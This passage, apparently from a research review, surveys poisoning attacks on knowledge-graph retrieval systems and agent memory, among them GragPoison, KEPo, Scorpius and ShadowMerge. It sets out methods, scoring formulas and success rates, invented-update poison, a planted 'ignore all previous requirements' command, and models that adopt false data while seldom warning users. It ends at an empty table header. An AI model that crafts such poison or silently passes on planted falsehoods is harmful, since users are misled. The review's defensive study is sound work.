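Telling the agent to be careful did little in two studies. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added instructions to verify all tool responses independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised. The models acknowledged the instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. In the search task used by Yang and colleagues, an instruction to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 75% to 70% without hurting accuracy on correct results. An instruction to compare results with the model's own knowledge lowered adoption to 68%, but it also reduced accuracy on correct results from 94% to 91%.

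Noticing a problem does not always stop a model from adopting an error either. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, and found that the models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of them. Across all the models and both tasks, only 4% of the final answers that adopted an error warned the user about it.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues then tried a sceptical review, in which the same model had to reconsider its first answer. When they asked whether an attacker could have injected `ValidateAndSanitizeInput`, the models detected the forgery in 97% to 100% of the trials with a tool. With the data inline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in every trial, GPT-5-mini in 43% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 27%. The difference may partly be because the artificial tool gave the same reply to every query, which the models may have treated as suspicious once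 asked about an attacker.

That question already names the culprit, which a defender would not normally know. When the follow-up asked only about the quality and origin of the evidence, the results were useless:

| Model | Flagged poisoned data | Flagged clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 73% |

Such a reviewer objects to everything equally often. The pointed question may have the same fault, since the study gives no false-alarm rate for it. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) also points out that showing the reviewer the first answer can focus the check but can also anchor the reviewer to that answer.

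### Checking against another source

Agents accepted the poisoned claim much less often when they could check it against the source code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a tool for searching the code, where the sanitiser was missing, alongside the poisoned graph. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer accepted the claim in any of ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight. The models most often reported the contradiction and recommended investigating it.

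The code search worked where the work items had failed because it showed directly whether a function existed, whereas a function can exist without ever having had a work item. Bronder found a similar effect in an earlier run with a reliable checking tool. Claude Opus 5 used the tool every time and adopted none of 96 false records.

The second source has to be independent of the first, because an agent that repeats its query to a poisoned graph gets the same false row again. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading search results affect a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that need several facts. The model scored 45 out of 100 with correct search results, 22 with no evidence and 5 when every result was misleading. It scored 39 when an early result was misleading but later ones were correct.

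An attacker can respond by poisoning both sources, but planting a function in the source code means getting it past code review. Changing a property of a real function in the graph is harder to catch, because a search for the function's name would confirm that it exists, and the agent would have to read the code to see that the property is false. Nobody has tested this case. Many graphs also have no equivalent of source code to check against. For example, a graph of public facts or medical knowledge may be the only structured record its users have.

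An older copy of the graph can serve as a partial check. Agents flagged the new sanitiser node as suspicious when they saw an earlier snapshot that lacked it. The check failed for changed properties, as the test with old and new values showed.

### Closing the write path

Unlike all these defences, read-only access does not depend on the model's judgement, because an agent cannot poison a graph that its session cannot write to. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend it as the main defence. In the graph they studied, the weakness was a login shared by all the tools, and they tested it with the operators' permission. Their results show what happens once an attacker has write access, but provide little evidence of how often attackers obtain it.

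In Neo4j's server, read-only mode is off by default, so agents can see the write tool unless someone turns the mode on. GitHub's *GHSA-X3CV-R3G3-FPG9* (2026), a security advisory from April, reports that certain database procedures could bypass the mode in an experimental Neo4j server before version 0.6.0, and that only restricting the database login can guarantee limits on what the server does. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35402* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as low in severity. releasealert.dev's *neo4j-contrib/mcp-neo4j*, a record of the software's releases and flaws, lists an earlier flaw that let a malicious website call the tools of a server running on a visitor's own computer.

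Even when agents have read-only access, administrators and the programs that add new data can still write to the graph. If those programs extract facts from documents, an attacker can poison the graph through a document, without a database login. Neo4j's conference talk *Structure Is Not Security* (2026), which covers graphs used as agent memory, argues for this reason that the database is the wrong place to look for a defence.

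## How text becomes a graph, and what extraction does to a planted claim

Microsoft GraphRAG is the best-known system that builds a knowledge graph from documents. Edge, Trinh and colleagues designed it for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are (*From Local to Global*, 2024). A retriever that returns a few chunks cannot answer those questions well.

### From chunks to a graph

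GraphRAG first cuts each document into chunks. Edge and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), each overlapping the next by 100. Microsoft's documentation page *Indexing Dataflow* lists a default of 300 tokens, while a newer copy on the documentation host Mintlify lists 1,200. Chunk size affects how much of the text reaches the graph. In a sample from HotpotQA, GPT-4 found almost twice as many mentions of entities with 600-token chunks as with 2,400-token chunks. GraphRAG can therefore ask the model whether it missed any entities and, if so, have it try again.

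The model reads each chunk and lists the entities in it, with a name, a type and a short description for each. The prompt specifies which types to look for, which by default are broad ones such as people, places and organisations. For each pair of clearly related entities, the model writes a sentence describing how they are related and rates how strong the relation is. A relation in this graph is therefore free text, whereas Wikidata uses fixed labels such as "currency".

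The model can add claims that the source text doesn't state. Edge and colleagues give the example of a news item about NeoChip, an invented chipmaker that Quantum Systems bought in 2016 and that has just listed its shares. From this, the model infers that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until the listing.

Next, GraphRAG merges the results from all the chunks. Entities with the same name and type become one node, and relations between the same two entities become one edge. Edge and colleagues matched names exactly, so "Marovia" and "Republic of Marovia" would remain two nodes. A language model condenses the descriptions collected for each node and edge into a single description. An edge's weight is the number of times its relation was found. In one of their tests, 3,197 chunks of news articles produced 15,754 nodes and 19,520 edges.

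Finally, a clustering algorithm groups the nodes into communities, and a language model writes a summary of each. The original chunks stay in the store, and the system embeds them along with the descriptions and summaries.

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) presents its system as a faster alternative. The system extracts and merges in much the same way but has no communities. It stores a paragraph of text for each entity and relation, under search keys. An entity's only key is its name, while a relation can have several, including broad themes. A language model picks out specific and general keywords from each question, and the system matches them to entities and relations, then adds their immediate neighbours in the graph.

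LightRAG extracts a small graph from each new document and adds the nodes and edges to the existing graph instead of rebuilding it. This saves work and lets a planted document take effect soon after it arrives.

Either way, the graph is too large for anyone to proofread. In the LightRAG system that He built from two volumes of British building guidance, 850 chunks became 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations.

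### One planted passage, step by step

Suppose an attacker wants the system to name the wrong currency for the country where the fictional Velden Observatory is located. Using the method of Zou and colleagues, the attacker publishes a page that repeats the user's question and then states that the observatory is in Marovia, where people pay in Ostrian florins.

The page is short enough to fit in one chunk. By default, GraphRAG does not put text from two documents in one chunk, so the extractor processes the planted text on its own. It will probably list the observatory and Marovia as entities. Whether it lists the florin depends on the entity types in the prompt. If these are only people, places and organisations, the florin may appear only in the description of Marovia, or not at all.

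If the operator has included currencies, the extractor returns three entities and two relations, one between the observatory and Marovia and one between Marovia and the florin. The copied question adds nothing because it contains no statement. The table uses invented numbers to show what merging might do.

| Item in the graph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of Marovia | 9 | 10, one of which mentions the florin |
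| Weight of "Velden Observatory – Marovia" | 4 | 5 |
| Weight of "Marovia – Marovian crown" | 6 | 6 |
| Weight of "Marovia – Ostrian florin" | no such edge | 1 |

Half of the attacker's effort has gone into confirming something true. The false relation is now in the graph, but as a weak edge beside a strong one. The two edges do not merge, because they lead to different entities. The two claims are combined only when the model condenses ten descriptions of Marovia into one, and nine of those ten come from genuine documents.

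### Why passages written for text retrieval lose force

Opening a planted passage with a copy of the user's question does little against GraphRAG, which begins its search for specific facts by comparing the question with entity descriptions. Liang and colleagues point out that the extractor often paraphrases or cuts the passage's opening. It does the same to an optimised string, so the white-box version of PoisonedRAG offers little advantage here. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *KEPo* that an opening modelled on the question rarely contains a complete triple to extract.

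Planted commands are even less effective, according to Chen and colleagues. An instruction to ignore all previous requirements contains no entities or relations, so nothing from it enters the graph. This is true, but the extractor is itself a language model and has to read the command first, so the command might still change what the extractor does with the rest of the chunk.

Liang and colleagues report that the extractor may also leave out the false statement itself, the critical part of a planted passage. When the input contains both the true and the false claim, the model tends to write the accurate description, even with explicit instructions and with randomness set to zero. They attribute this to a preference for coherent and reliable knowledge.

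If the attacker has added a separate document, the true and false claims will seldom share a chunk, so they probably conflict mostly at merging. According to Microsoft's documentation, the merged summary should capture all the distinct information in the descriptions, which favours keeping the false claim even if it appears only once. The model's preference for the truth may also be weaker for private facts, which it has no other way of knowing.

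A false relation that survives merging still has to be retrieved. GraphRAG selects the entities whose descriptions best match the question and collects their relations. It ranks relations between two selected entities above those with only one, and within each group it ranks relations higher if their entities have many links. Liang and colleagues use the example of Stuxnet, malware that uses a method called DLL injection. If a planted passage claims that user training protects against it, "user training" enters the graph as a new entity with hardly any links, while "DLL injection" already has many. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that isolated false facts tend to form small communities of their own, which rank low.

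This handicap depends on which answer the attacker chooses. The Ostrian florin would already have links if the collection contained documents about Ostria, and an attacker can also plant extra text to give a new entity more links. Liang and colleagues planted such text in their own graph attack, and success rose steeply with the first few supporting links. That makes low rank the best supported of these explanations. They report observations, but no counts, for omission and the preference for true claims.

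Extraction also doesn't keep the original passage from reaching the generator. Chen and colleagues write that the graph does prevent this, but GraphRAG still retrieves chunks, and the LightRAG system in He's paper placed up to 20 of them in the prompt. PoisonedRAG succeeded on more than half of the questions that Liang and colleagues put to the two graph systems, and planted chunks that reached the generator intact may account for some of those successes.

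### Writing for the extractor

The passages discussed so far were written for a different kind of retriever, but an attacker who knows how the extractor works can write text that it will accept. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed this for medical graphs in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, before most of the research on GraphRAG. They asked whether one fake paper could make a drug look relevant to a disease. Researchers use graphs built from the medical literature to look for new uses of existing drugs, and many of these graphs include preprints, which anyone can upload without peer review.

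They built their graph from 3,818,528 abstracts without using a language model, and it linked 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. One program marked the drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence, another analysed the grammar, and a table translated the chain of words between two marked names into a relation. If different sentences gave different relations for the same pair, a majority vote decided which one to keep. That rule doesn't protect a pair that no genuine paper has linked, because no genuine relation competes with the fake one.

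Yang and colleagues first added a single false link directly to the graph, without going through text. This put 64.3% of the promoted drugs among the top ten for the target disease, up from 1.9%. The ranking came from learned vectors, like those in the older attacks on knowledge graph embeddings, so these figures measure a drug's position in a list, not what a language model would answer.

They then tested extraction separately. For each of 2,000 unlinked drug-disease pairs, they swapped the two names into a real abstract. This crude text failed for most pairs, but each of the four extractors found the false relation for at least 30% of them. When the researchers also replaced 60% of the words at random, each extractor still found it for at least 20%.

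Their full method, Scorpius, does better because it adapts a genuine sentence that the extractor has already turned into a relation. It first chooses a link to plant, which may be an indirect one that attracts less suspicion, then finds a sentence that yielded the same kind of relation and swaps in the new names. ChatGPT writes an abstract around the sentence, and a smaller biomedical model rewords the text but keeps the words between the two names, on which the extractor relies. Adding one such abstract to the 3.8 million moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

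For a single disease, this worked nearly as well as inserting the link directly, so extraction did little to weaken the attack, at least when the extractor's rules were known and fixed. A language model is less predictable, so an attacker could be less sure that a sentence that worked once would work again.

Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, which fits with well-connected entities being harder to displace. In most of the settings compared, a graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. A filter for suspicious links reduced the effect at its strictest setting but also discarded many genuine links. Checking the text instead did not solve the problem, since 78.2% of the fake papers passed a strict test based on GPT-4.

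### Changing a few words of a genuine document

Scorpius adds a document, whereas *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who only edits existing text, such as a Wikipedia article. This avoids several of the obstacles above. The edit can remove the true claim, so that nothing in the chunk contradicts the false one, and the entities keep their existing links.

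Their targeted attack aims at the answer to a particular question. It picks an entity in the question and looks for the community in which a change to that entity would matter most, using the score

$$V = \frac{(1 + D_e)(1 + C_e)}{\log(1 + L)}$$

where $D_e$ measures how many links the entity has in the community, $C_e$ how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and $L$ is the length of the community summary. A well-connected entity in a community with a short summary scores highest. The attacker then takes the chunks behind the entity and its immediate neighbours and ranks them by

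$$0.5\,S_{\text{graph}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{semantic}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{attitude}}$$

The three terms stand for the importance of the chunk's entity in that neighbourhood, the chunk's similarity to the question, and the emotional tone of the text. GPT-4o rewrites the top chunks, changing facts or tone while keeping the style. GraphRAG then builds its graph from the altered text.

| Text | Attack success | PoisonedRAG on the same text | Fewest words changed | Average words changed |
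|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 48 | 155 |
| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 89.5% | 68.9% | 76 | 325 |
| Wikipedia on the Japanese asset price bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 113 | 334 |

Rewriting only the top chunk gave a success rate of 55.8%. Rewriting two chunks raised it to 81.3%, and three raised it to 91.2%. Further edits made little difference.

Wen and colleagues highlight 93.1% success with 48 changed words out of 94,496, or less than 0.06%. But 48 words was the smallest edit, while the success rate covers all the questions, for which the average edit was three times as large. The total also looks like a count of characters, since *The Little Prince* has fewer than 20,000 words in English. If so, the share of words changed would be about five times higher, though still under 1% on average.

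Wen and colleagues state that the attacker cannot see the graph, but their attack calculates its scores from the graph's communities. An attacker could build a copy to guide the attack by running the same open-source software on the public text, but a different language model would extract a somewhat different graph. The results are best read as showing what an attacker with a good copy can do.

The universal attack tries to spoil answers in general. A text may introduce Marovia by name and then call it "it" or "the country". The extractor has to recognise that these words refer to Marovia to attach the facts in those sentences to the right node. If an attacker changes "it adopted the crown in 1996" to "the northern state adopted the crown in 1996", the extractor may create a separate entity called "northern state" and attach the currency to that. The graph then contains both halves of the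 chain from the observatory to the crown, but no link between them.

To find such edits, a language model lists the expressions in each chunk that refer to the same thing and proposes small rewrites that obscure the connection. The attack picks the rewrite that most changes the entities and relations extracted from that chunk, so it does not need the whole graph. Wen and colleagues write that the selection also favours rewrites close to the original in meaning, but their published formula gives less similar rewrites a higher score. Unless that is a misprint, some edits may have changed the facts as well as the references.

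The attack changed 60 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 in *The Little Prince*. Accuracy on questions that combine several facts fell from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to what they referred to, lowered accuracy only to 85% in both systems. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so with 20 questions the drop for GraphRAG would be from 19 correct answers to 10. That is still a large drop, and the synonym test suggests that rebuilding the graph from slightly altered text is not enough to cause it.

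The evidence that entities split is weaker. For the war article, only 56% of GraphRAG's original nodes and 28% of its edges remained after the attack. But splitting should increase the number of nodes, and that number fell from 347 to 327. Changing sixty words is also unlikely to have removed some 270 edges directly. A language model seldom extracts exactly the same graph twice, and Wen and colleagues do not report how much the graph changes when the text stays the same.

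Edge and colleagues expected GraphRAG to cope well with duplicate entities, because duplicates usually end up in the same community and the community's summary combines them. This may hold for two spellings of a name that share most of their neighbours, but a vague "northern state" with a single link has much less to connect it to Marovia. Edge and colleagues also focused mainly on broad questions about a collection, while Wen and colleagues asked questions that depend on particular links.

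The best text filter, a language model that classified chunks as clean or poisoned, caught only 12% of the chunks from the targeted attack and 10% of those from the universal one. But each graph in these tests came from a single document, so no other source stated the facts the attacker had changed. In a larger collection, other articles would still name Marovia and its currency correctly, and the attacker would have to edit those too.

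## Competing relations and invented updates

An attacker who cannot edit the other articles about Marovia can instead claim that those articles are out of date. Liang and colleagues based their graph attack, GragPoison, on such claims and planted them where they would be retrieved for many questions.

### Choosing relations that many questions share

GragPoison starts from a list of questions that the attacker wants the system to get wrong. The attacker sees neither the documents nor the graph, so a language model breaks each question into steps and guesses which relations an answer needs. Suppose the list contains these four questions:

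| Question | Relations it needs |
|---|---|
| What currency do people use in the country where the Velden Observatory stands? | Observatory's location; Marovia's currency |
| What language do people speak in the country where the Velden Observatory stands? | Observatory's location; Marovia's language |
| Who prints the banknotes of Marovia's currency? | Marovia's currency; the currency's printer |
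| What is Marovia's currency named after? | Marovia's currency; the origin of its name |

A false relation can corrupt the answer to every question that depends on it, so the attacker wants the smallest set of relations that affects all four questions. Finding that set is the set-cover problem, which can take impractically long to solve exactly for large lists, so GragPoison uses a greedy method. It picks the relation that the most remaining questions depend on, removes those questions, and repeats.

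Three of the four questions depend on Marovia's currency, two depend on the observatory's location, and the other relations are used in one question each. The attacker therefore picks the currency first, which leaves only the question about language. The location now covers only that question, as does Marovia's language, so the attacker can pick either. Two false relations cover all four questions, whereas PoisonedRAG would write separate passages for each question.

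### A replacement and its supporting links

For each chosen relation, GragPoison plants a competing relation, which keeps the subject and the kind of relation but has a different object of the same type. "Marovia, currency, Ostrian florin" would compete with the true triple about the crown. The planted text should be similar to all the questions $X_r$ that need the relation $r$, so ideally the attacker would find

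$$d_r^* = \arg\max_{d} \sum_{x \in X_r} \mathrm{sim}(\mathrm{emb}(x), \mathrm{emb}(d))$$

where $\mathrm{emb}$ computes an embedding. A text that repeated every question would score well but would grow with the list. Liang and colleagues take a shortcut: they keep the likely wording of the true relation and swap the object. Questions about Marovian money already resemble a sentence about Marovian money.

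On its own, the false sentence would contradict the true one, so GragPoison adds a date, a denial and a reason. In the running example, the page might state that Marovia has not used the crown since a recent date because it joined a currency union with Ostria. The older documents can then all have been true when they were written, and the generator has a reason to prefer the newer claim.

The florin may still have too few links to rank well in GraphRAG, so the attacker writes more texts that connect other entities, such as Ostria's central bank, to both the florin and Marovia. These links raise the florin's rank and put more of the entities relevant to the question in the florin's community, which makes GraphRAG more likely to retrieve that community's summary. By default, GragPoison uses three versions of the main claim and five supporting entities for each false relation. It scatters these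 texts across the collection because an extractor may miss some if they are all in one chunk.

### What GragPoison achieved

Liang and colleagues tested the attack on four sets of about 300 questions that each require two facts to answer. One set comes from MuSiQue, a public benchmark of multi-fact questions, and the others cover geography, medicine and computer security. The table shows untargeted success against GraphRAG when GPT-4o wrote the poison.

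| Questions | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | Questions affected per false relation | GragPoison's text per question, relative to PoisonedRAG's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 3.4 | 82% |
| Geography | 59.3% | 76.1% | 3.4 | 68% |
| Medicine | 58.9% | 75.8% | 3.2 | 81% |
| Computer security | 68.4% | 96.4% | 2.3 | 84% |

On the geography questions, GragPoison used 104.7 tokens of poisoned text per question, 32% less than PoisonedRAG's 154.2. The paper advertises a 68% reduction, but 68% is the proportion of PoisonedRAG's text that GragPoison used. The reductions on the other three sets were between 16% and 19%. When the smaller model Llama 3.1-8B wrote the poison, the reductions were larger, but none exceeded 58%, and success on geography fell to 58.7%.

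Even these savings depend on questions sharing relations. Liang and colleagues chose MuSiQue partly because its annotations mark which questions do, and they acknowledge that the attack is less efficient without such overlap. Much of the saving also disappears when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, because each question then needs its own supporting text. In these targeted attacks, GragPoison used about 12% more text than PoisonedRAG on MuSiQue, 13% more on geography, and slightly less on the other two sets. Its success rate hardly changed and ranged from 73.8% to 95.0%.

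The targeted results are also better evidence that the attack works. Untargeted success counts any wrong answer, including those GraphRAG would have given without the attack, and Liang and colleagues do not report its error rate before the attack. The comparison with PoisonedRAG is less certain, because the paper lists exactly the same success rates for it in both kinds of attack. That could only happen if every wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted, or if the figures were carried over from one kind of attack to the other.

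Some of the answers were wrong. Given planted claims dated 1 January 2025, GraphRAG described Los Angeles as currently the most populous city in the United States, a mistake that its underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, would be unlikely to make on its own. Other answers mixed true and false information. When asked how to treat a patient with a certain set of symptoms, GraphRAG recommended drugs for the planted disease and then for the true one.

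Liang and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time to find out which mattered, this time assuming that the attacker knew which part of the graph each question used. Success fell by an average of 18.3 percentage points without the claim to be more recent, 11.6 without the reason for the change, and 7.0 without the explicit denial. The drop from removing the claim to be more recent ranged from 4.9 points in medicine to 32.9 in computer security. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on what it learned when it sees a date after the end of its training. That is plausible, but they only removed the dates and did not compare earlier dates with later ones.

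Supporting relations mattered more. Going from none to three raised success by 40 to 60 points, while going from five to ten added only about one. Without any supporting relations, GragPoison would probably do no better than PoisonedRAG. A claim that the florin has replaced the crown therefore helps only if the florin also has enough links for GraphRAG to retrieve it.

### A false history

KEPo, short for Knowledge Evolution Poison, turns the claim of a recent change into a whole history. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can put questions to the system but cannot see its documents or graph. The attacker first asks the target question to learn the system's current answer, then has a language model write a short text in chronological order:

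1. an invented earlier state of affairs
2. a transition from it to the true fact
3. the true fact itself
4. developments that cast doubt on it
5. the false answer, dated to the time of the attack and credited to an authority.

For the observatory question, the text might state that Marovia once tied its money to Ostria's, later issued its own crown, found the crown unstable, and has now adopted the florin. A medical example from the paper itself begins with early research on PET scans, presents MRI and colonoscopy as the standard tests for rectal cancer, and ends with an invented international report in favor of PET scans and genetic profiling. The true fact in the middle names entities already in the graph, which links the false claim to a well-connected part of it.

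To attack several questions at once, KEPo links the histories whose false answers are most alike. It finds the best-connected entity in each history and invents relations between these entities, so that the separate pieces of poison form a larger community.

Chen and colleagues tested KEPo on MuSiQue and on a benchmark made from old novels and cancer guidelines. An attack succeeded only if the response gave the attacker's answer and nothing that contradicted it. The table averages success over the three sets of questions. Local search starts from entities that match the question, and global search starts from broader material such as community summaries. HippoRAG 2 is another system that retrieves from an extracted graph.

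| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo | KEPo, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% | 52.1% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% | 62.8% |
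| Ordinary text store | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 80.8% |

KEPo clearly did best on the graphs, but linking the histories added less than two points. Success levelled off at about five linked texts and fell slightly at eight, perhaps because the additional answers had less in common.

The comparison with GragPoison is of limited value because Chen and colleagues reimplemented that attack and allowed it one poisoned text per question, whereas Liang and colleagues used eight for each false relation and found that the supporting texts were essential. The GraphRAG figures also come from nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version that ranks community summaries and uses only the top few during global search. Full GraphRAG goes through the communities in batches and combines the results, so its global search might respond differently to the attack.

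KEPo could succeed without its text ranking first in retrieval. On the medical questions with LightRAG, the text ranked first only about 5% of the time, but it appeared in the top ten for 69% of local searches and 78% of global ones. The attack succeeded on 57% of local searches and 43% of global ones.

### Does the perplexity argument hold?

Chen and colleagues explain KEPo's success in terms of conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text $Y$ is to a language model that has just read $X$:

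$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in $Y$. Let $f$ be the true fact, $f^*$ the false one and $L$ the invented history between them. The false fact is improbable given the true one, so stating it alone produces a high perplexity. With the history in between, the probability becomes

$$p(L, f^* \mid f) = p(L \mid f)\; p(f^* \mid L, f)$$

Chen and colleagues make two assumptions. They take the last factor to be close to 1, because the history leads straight to the false fact, and they take the history to be more probable than the bare false fact, so that $p(L \mid f) > p(f^* \mid f)$. If $L$ and $f^*$ each have about $l$ tokens, it follows that

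$$p(L \mid f)^{-1/2l} < p(f^* \mid f)^{-1/l}$$

The history and the false fact together would then be less surprising, token for token, than the false fact alone.

The two assumptions are hard to reconcile. If the history makes the florin's adoption almost certain, the adoption must be at least about as probable as the history, because it occurs in nearly every case where the history is true. If the probabilities are of exact wordings rather than events, the last factor cannot be close to 1, because no model would predict the exact wording of a 40-word passage with near certainty.

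Much of the inequality also comes from averaging over more tokens. Suppose the bare false claim has a perplexity of 100. A text twice as long with the same total probability has a perplexity of 10. The attacker could get the same reduction by padding the claim with predictable words. Chen and colleagues report no perplexity measurements, and GraphRAG does not use perplexity to decide what enters the graph or how high it ranks.

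The experiments give better evidence than the theory that invented histories make the attack more effective. On the questions about novels, KEPo succeeded in 63.3% of LightRAG's local searches. Removing the path into the true fact lowered this to 45.4%, removing the path out of it to 46.5%, and removing both to 36.6%. However, each cut also shortened the text and may have removed entities that tied it to the graph. In a separate test with GraphRAG, success rose quickly with length up to about 100 words, so some of the loss may be due to the shorter text rather than a less convincing story.

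### False recency in plain text

The technique also works without a graph. CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, labels the true answer as outdated and presents the false one as current. It fills the two answers into a fixed sentence, with no invented history, and this reached 97% in CorruptRAG's original evaluation, according to *Architecture Matters* (2026). CorruptRAG also did surprisingly well on graphs in the tests by Chen and colleagues. On MuSiQue with GraphRAG's local search, it succeeded on 79.7% of questions, against 83.2% for KEPo, which does invent a history.

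*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed invented update on text stores. The attack plants one document per question. Each document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of targets, depending on the generator. CorruptRAG's fixed sentence succeeded on 47% to 58%, and a version reworded by a language model succeeded on 73% to 77%. On MS-MARCO, ToxicRAG's advantage over the best rival attack was at most four percentage points. The stores were tiny, with fewer than 130 genuine passages for Natural Questions, and each result comes from a single run.

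The ranking figures suggest that an invented update helps mainly after retrieval, when the generator has to choose between two answers. A planted document ranked first for 90% of the Natural Questions targets under PoisonedRAG, but for only 47% under ToxicRAG. Yet PoisonedRAG succeeded on at most 46% of targets when limited to one document per question. An invented update lets the generator accept the genuine documents as descriptions of the past, whereas a direct falsehood requires it to reject them.

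### Conflicting entries in an agent's memory

Some AI agents keep a graph of what they have learned from earlier conversations, and several users may share it. Each message can change the graph, so an attacker does not need to publish a document. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ShadowMerge* that one ordinary message from a normal account can plant a relation that later misleads another user's agent.

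The attacker plants a relation that has the same subject as a true one but a conflicting value, and the memory system treats the two relation types as equivalent. One target question was whether increasing nitric oxide is crucial to certain effects of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. The true answer was yes, and the attacker planted a relation marking it as not crucial.

The attacker cannot see the shared graph, so ShadowMerge builds a rough substitute from public questions and texts. It scores each entity $a$ in the target question by

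$$U(a) = S_{\text{ext}}(a) \cdot S_{\text{coll}}(a) \cdot \sigma(a)$$

The three factors estimate how reliably an extractor recognises the entity, how rarely its names are confused with other entities' names, and how often future questions will reach it. ShadowMerge then picks a relation name that the memory is likely to merge with the true one, chooses a false value, and searches for a natural wording that the system will retrieve for the target question but not for unrelated ones.

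Luo and colleagues tested this on Mem0, a widely used memory system, with GPT-5.5 running the agents and extracting the graph. Over 565 questions about medicine, shopping and office tools, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time on average. A version of GragPoison adapted to ordinary messages succeeded 43.5% of the time, and a plain false statement did so 28.9% of the time. Agents still completed 97.3% of unrelated tasks correctly, compared with 98.4% before any attack.

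The planted relation entered the right part of the graph in 95.8% of cases, and the agent retrieved it in 94.8%. Almost every retrieval therefore led to the attacker's answer, whereas the generators that Zhao and colleagues tested often ignored false triples. But Luo and colleagues used small test memories, each with 20 unrelated conversations and only one genuine conversation about the target, followed by the attacker's message. They found that raising the number of unrelated conversations to 40 made little difference, but they did not try adding more true statements about the target, a change that had greatly weakened PoisonedRAG on text.

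ShadowMerge works because the memory stores both competing values without deciding which is correct, so the agent has to choose between them. Its message can be worded as an update, but the attack does not depend on an invented history. In a check on 30 targets, having a language model reword the message before storage left average success unchanged at 91.3%, since the new wording usually kept the same entity, relation and value.

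### When facts really change

Trusting the latest entry in such conflicts would let an attacker replace a true fact by adding a newer false one. Trusting the oldest entry would stop the attack, but it would also stop the system from accepting real updates. For example, Croatia replaced the kuna with the euro in January 2023. On the day of the change, a page announcing it had the same features as the false page about Marovia: a recent date, a denial of the old fact and a reason. Most existing documents still named the kuna.

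Tracking how facts change over time does not solve this by itself. Luo and colleagues repeated part of their test on Graphiti, a memory system designed for such tracking. The attack's success rate on the office tasks fell from 92% to 80%, but only because Graphiti attached fewer of the planted relations to the right entity. Every planted relation it did attach correctly still led to the attacker's answer, though the check covered only ten targets.

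A real change usually leaves other traces, since banks, shops and newspapers will soon mention the euro too. GragPoison's supporting relations imitate these traces, so agreement between documents is useful only if they come from independent sources. Knowing the source helps more than reading the text closely. Labeling suspect passages as less trustworthy roughly halved GragPoison's success on MuSiQue.

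Building rules change regularly by official amendment, and He tested how a source-based defence handles a genuine one. The defence blocked text chunks from documents that were not on an approved list. He left a real amendment off the list, as might happen soon after its publication, and found no measurable loss of accuracy. In 14 of the 16 questions where He could check, the amendment's wording had still reached the generator through LightRAG's descriptions of entities and relations, which carry no record of which document they came from. Poison reached the generator by the same route, and invented amendment notices also appeared in the system's answers. Having the new wording did not ensure that the system could identify which rules were in force. LightRAG failed to name the right document in both questions that asked which official document a value belonged to.

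## Text and graph attacks compared on the same system

GragPoison and KEPo show that attacks written for graphs can succeed, but not whether a graph is harder to poison than a text store. To test that, researchers have to run the same attack on a text store and on a graph built from the same documents. To learn whether a text attack or a graph attack does more damage to a system that uses a graph, they have to run both attacks on the same system.

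### What has to stay the same

In either case, the documents, questions, amount of poison, language model and scoring have to stay fixed. Accuracy before the attack also matters if any wrong answer counts as a successful attack. Suppose a text store gets 40% of the questions wrong without an attack, and a graph system gets 20% wrong. If the attack then spoils half of the correct answers on each, its measured success rates are 70% and 60%. The graph looks ten points safer, although the attack was equally effective on both.

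*Architecture Matters*, which compares four retrieval systems without graphs, guards against this by measuring accuracy before the attack. Three had nearly equal accuracy, so the large differences between them under attack must come from their design. The fourth was only 56.6% accurate, largely because it gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions.

The scoring rule can also change which system looks better. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes answers that only mention the attacker's claim from answers that endorse it, and finds that defences can rank differently depending on which criterion is used.

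### The same text attack with and without a graph

Liang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG on a plain text store, GraphRAG and LightRAG, planting five short passages per question. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

| Questions | Plain text store | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
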